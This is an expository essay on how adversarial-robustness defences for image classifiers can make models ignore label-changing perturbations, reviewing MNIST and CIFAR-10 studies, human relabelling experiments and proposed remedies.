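A defence makes a model ignore too much when it forces the same predicted label across changes that alter the correct label. The defended radius is the size of the largest perturbation against which a defence tries to keep the prediction constant, and a model ignores perturbations within that radius if its predicted label stays the same for all of them. Defences have made models ignore too much on MNIST, at radii that researchers treated as safe. At the radius usual for CIFAR-10, the correct label seems to change for a minority of pictures.

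Defences such as adversarial training make a model respond less to changes along attack directions, and in the extreme the model stops responding to those changes at all. This helps only if the true label also stays constant along those directions, at least as far out as the model's answer does.

### One radius for every direction

Most defences use a norm ball, the set of all pictures within a distance ε of a given picture. Tramèr and colleagues argue in a 2020 paper that no such ball matches human judgement. They call a distance "aligned" if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same true label than to any picture with a different one. Ordinary norms fail this test. In one ImageNet photograph, for example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

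The trade-off follows from comparing the defended radius with ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label.

- If ε is below ε*(x), some pictures with the same true label lie outside the ball. The model may misclassify them, which leaves it open to sensitivity-based attacks.
- If ε is above ε*(x) and the defence works, the ball contains a picture of another class that the model labels like x. That picture is an invariance-based adversarial example.

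The failure is certain in the second case but only possible in the first. The argument shows that making a classifier robust inside a ball of fixed size can't guarantee both kinds of robustness. It doesn't show that the two kinds inherently conflict, because a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would avoid both failures.

Suppose all pictures lie on a line, with a real 3 at 0, a real 5 at 0.8 and the true boundary at 0.4. With a defended radius of 0.5, the model should output "3" from −0.5 to 0.5 and "5" from 0.3 to 1.3. These ranges overlap because the 3 and the 5 are less than twice the radius apart, so no classifier can meet both requirements. If training favours the 3 and puts the model's boundary at 0.5, the model classifies the picture at 0.45 as a 3 although it is really a 5. This picture is an invariance-based example for an attacker who starts from the 3.

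If the real 5 is moved to 1.2 and the true boundary stays at 0.4, the ranges no longer overlap, and a model with its boundary at 0.6 passes every robustness test on these two pictures. The model still misclassifies everything between 0.4 and 0.6, but the error goes undetected because no training or test picture lies there.

MNIST resembles this second case. Its pixels are nearly all close to black (0) or white (1), so two different digits almost always differ by nearly 1 in at least one pixel. This puts them far enough apart in the ℓ∞ norm for any radius below about 0.5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance*, the 2019 precursor by Jacobsen and colleagues, shows how a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white can fail. By changing pixels by 0.4, an attacker can fade the old digit from white to 0.6 and draw a new one on the black background at 0.4. Rounding undoes both changes,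 so the output stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, pictures that people read as a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

A better distance is one possible fix, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance, one labelled picture per class would be enough to classify any new picture, which would be closest to the one from its own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two pictures of the same class and 1 otherwise. But alignment is a very strict requirement because it covers every pair of pictures in the input space. A defence could work with just a cautious estimate of ε*(x) near real pictures.

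### Overly-robust features

Surprisingly, such models do well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly-robust features, which are properties of the data that predict the label and survive large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 per pixel don't affect it much, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

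In the formal model, the true label z is +1 or −1. The first entry of the input is z/2, and the oracle answers with its sign. The second entry equals z in most of the collected data, but only because the dataset's collectors left out unusual cases. Many other entries each contain a little information about z. A small share δ of the recorded labels is wrong.

Suppose the second entry disagrees with z in about 1% of cases and δ is also 1%. The table shows how often two simple classifiers still predict the recorded label under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation.

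| Classifier | Radius 0.4 | Radius 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first entry | 99% | 0% |
| Sign of the second entry | 98% | 98% |

At radius 0.4, the better choice is the first entry, which defines the label. At radius 0.99, an attacker can reverse that entry, so a defence that maximises this score must use the second entry instead. The resulting classifier looks very robust, but reversing the first entry changes the true label without changing the prediction, so the classifier's agreement with the oracle under attack is zero.

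The paper also states that the most accurate classifier for these data is vulnerable to tiny perturbations, but this doesn't follow from the model as written. The first entry reveals z, and the label errors are random, so no other entry can improve the prediction. The most accurate classifier therefore uses only the first entry and withstands any change below 0.5. It avoids both failures unless the defended radius is above 0.5.

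### Asking people to label the changed digits

To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues needed images altered so that people would read them as a different digit. For each test image, their algorithm applied small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training images of other digits, and picked one that was close to the test image as a target. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it then moved every pixel as far towards the target as the budget allowed. Under an ℓ0 budget, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only the clusters needed to make the new digit convincing, about 26 pixels on average. The algorithm didn't use the models being tested, so they were all tested on the same images.

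One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for each norm. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
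| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. The paper reports that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 pictures and reached no consensus on 18. That leaves 48, the number in the 2019 paper's text.

The next table shows how often models gave the new human label on the successfully changed pictures. Binary-ABS is a defence that works with black-and-white versions of the digits.

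| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The samples are small, with only 21 successful pictures at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, a different one agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 pictures, slightly less than some defended models, and on none of the ℓ∞ pictures. From those results alone, it would be hard to say that ℓ∞ defences made anything worse.

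In a better test, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) trained networks of a single design with defended radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues found the same effect within one design in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Adversarial training at radius 0.3 lowered accuracy on the hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

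### A correct proof about the wrong labels

The 2020 paper also tests a model proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the algorithm had changed within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on only 63% of these pictures (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

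These figures mainly measure how often people relabelled the pictures. They relabelled 37% of the algorithm's pictures and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so a model that kept every original label would score 63% and 12%. The proof correctly guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but at this radius the right answer often changes.

### Does the radius have to be too large?

The logical argument applies only when the defended radius exceeds ε*(x), but the experiments show that learned invariance extends beyond the radius used in training. Even the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on digits changed by 0.3 or 0.4.

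Protection against ordinary attacks doesn't extend in this way. A network trained at radius 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3. One likely reason is that PGD searches for the model's weakest direction, whereas the changed digits move towards another digit regardless of the model's weaknesses. A network can be insensitive to most large changes and still fail in a few directions.

On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, about a thirteenth of the 0.4 used on MNIST. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe changes of this size as imperceptible. They find that some pictures start to resemble another class at 16/255 and that many change class at 32/255. Low-contrast pictures change class at smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones.

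More recent evidence suggests that 8/255 is too large for some pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class.

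Those 727 pictures are 7.3% of the test set, so a model could score above 92.7% on the attacked pictures only by giving some of them labels that no longer fit. The exact share is uncertain because the labellers were few, belonged to the research team, and had misread some of the pictures before the attack.

The network's prediction changed on the invalid pictures, so they are not invariance-based examples for this network. In 39% of them, the network's new label was also the one most of the people chose. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, so it penalises the network for responding to a real change. Any excessive invariance would show up among the 7,371 attacked pictures on which the network kept the original label. The researchers assumed that people would also keep the original label on those pictures, but didn't test this.

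Whether a perturbation misleads people also depends on the network it was designed against. Earlier ImageNet research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that people are more easily misled by perturbations designed against robust networks, and some of those perturbations had small ℓ2 norms. A radius that looks safe with attacks on a weak network may therefore look unsafe as networks become more robust. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal case at 8/255 in which an audience mostly agreed with the model, seeing an attacked picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. The case involved only two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

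I think the evidence for excessive invariance is strong on MNIST but still indirect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nobody in these studies has changed natural images within the usual perturbation radius, had independent people relabel them, and compared networks trained at different radii.

### Changes far outside the radius

Adversarial training can make a network too insensitive to small changes in a picture but more sensitive than an ordinary network to large ones. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier research found it hard to make a robust network give similar logits to two pictures of different classes. This fits the more recognisable metamers of such networks.

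A model can also be unreliable far from the original picture. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by changing a picture by at least a given amount while keeping the model's prediction correct. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept its label on every picture after changes of ℓ2 length 16, which is about the ℓ2 length of the pictures. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the changed pictures. Many of them look like coloured noise, so they are not invariance-based examples in the strict sense, and neither are most late-stage metamers.

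Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success, and Borji reports a correlation of about zero between ordinary robustness and resistance to these large changes. That correlation is weak evidence about whether the two are related, because the attack succeeded almost every time, leaving little variation in resistance between models.

### Defences that address both failures

The most direct remedy is to train on both kinds of example. Rauter and colleagues generated 500 changed digits with the 2020 algorithm and had ten people label them because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network with those labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits to 7.9%.

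| Training | Normal digits | PGD, radius 0.3 | Hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on hand-edited digits, but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. Each of the last two columns is based on only 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

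Data augmentation needs no new labels. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, probably because some overly robust features depend on MNIST digits being centred. At large radii, these networks still did worse than an undefended one.

On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues wanted robustness at 16/255 without forcing constant answers on pictures that had changed class. Simply enlarging the radius of ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 had lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 65%. Their method gradually increases the radius and, once it passes 12/255, alternates between two kinds of training step:

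- One step uses attacks that also keep a learned perceptual distance small, so that the picture should look the same to people. The network has to keep its prediction.
- The other uses ordinary attacks, which may change the class. The target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the original and for a more strongly attacked version, so the prediction may shift.

Compared with a leading earlier method, this raised a large network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.17% to 58.04% and left clean accuracy at about 85%. At 16/255, accuracy under gradient-free attacks rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. The researchers chose these attacks because they seldom change the apparent class. They didn't ask people to relabel the images, so we don't know how well the network follows real changes of class.

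A defence can also cover only part of the image. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) have a person or another network mark the pixels that matter most for the class, then leave those pixels unperturbed during training so the network can stay sensitive to them. The method improved clean accuracy and kept a high degree of robustness, but they tested it only against sensitivity-based attacks.

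Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the ball with a region whose extent varies by picture and direction. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. To measure a perturbation's threat, they divide its component along each unsafe direction by the distance to the true boundary in that direction, then take the largest result. They prove that a perturbation with a threat below 1 never changes the true label, so a defence limited to such perturbations never requires the model to give a wrong answer.

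Computing the exact threat requires the true labels, which is the difficulty Tramèr and colleagues identified. In practice, the method uses the directions towards 50 training pictures from each of the other classes and treats half the distance to each picture as safe. If one of them is 100 away, a step of 40 straight towards it has a threat of 0.8, while a step of 40 at right angles to it has none. On ImageNet, this measure separated most blurred, noisy or compressed photographs from photographs of a different class, which the ℓ∞ norm couldn't do. A learned perceptual distance did about as well, but Muthukumar and colleagues note that such distances are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

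The approximation can still miss small objects. The photographs in the level-set experiments were typically about 149 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the safe distance towards another photograph would be about 75. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of only 19, which gives a threat of at most about 0.25. The threat would reach 1 only if one of the chosen training photographs lay within 38 of the original. A defence based on this measure could therefore train the model to keep answering "goldfinch" when the picture shows a pineapple.
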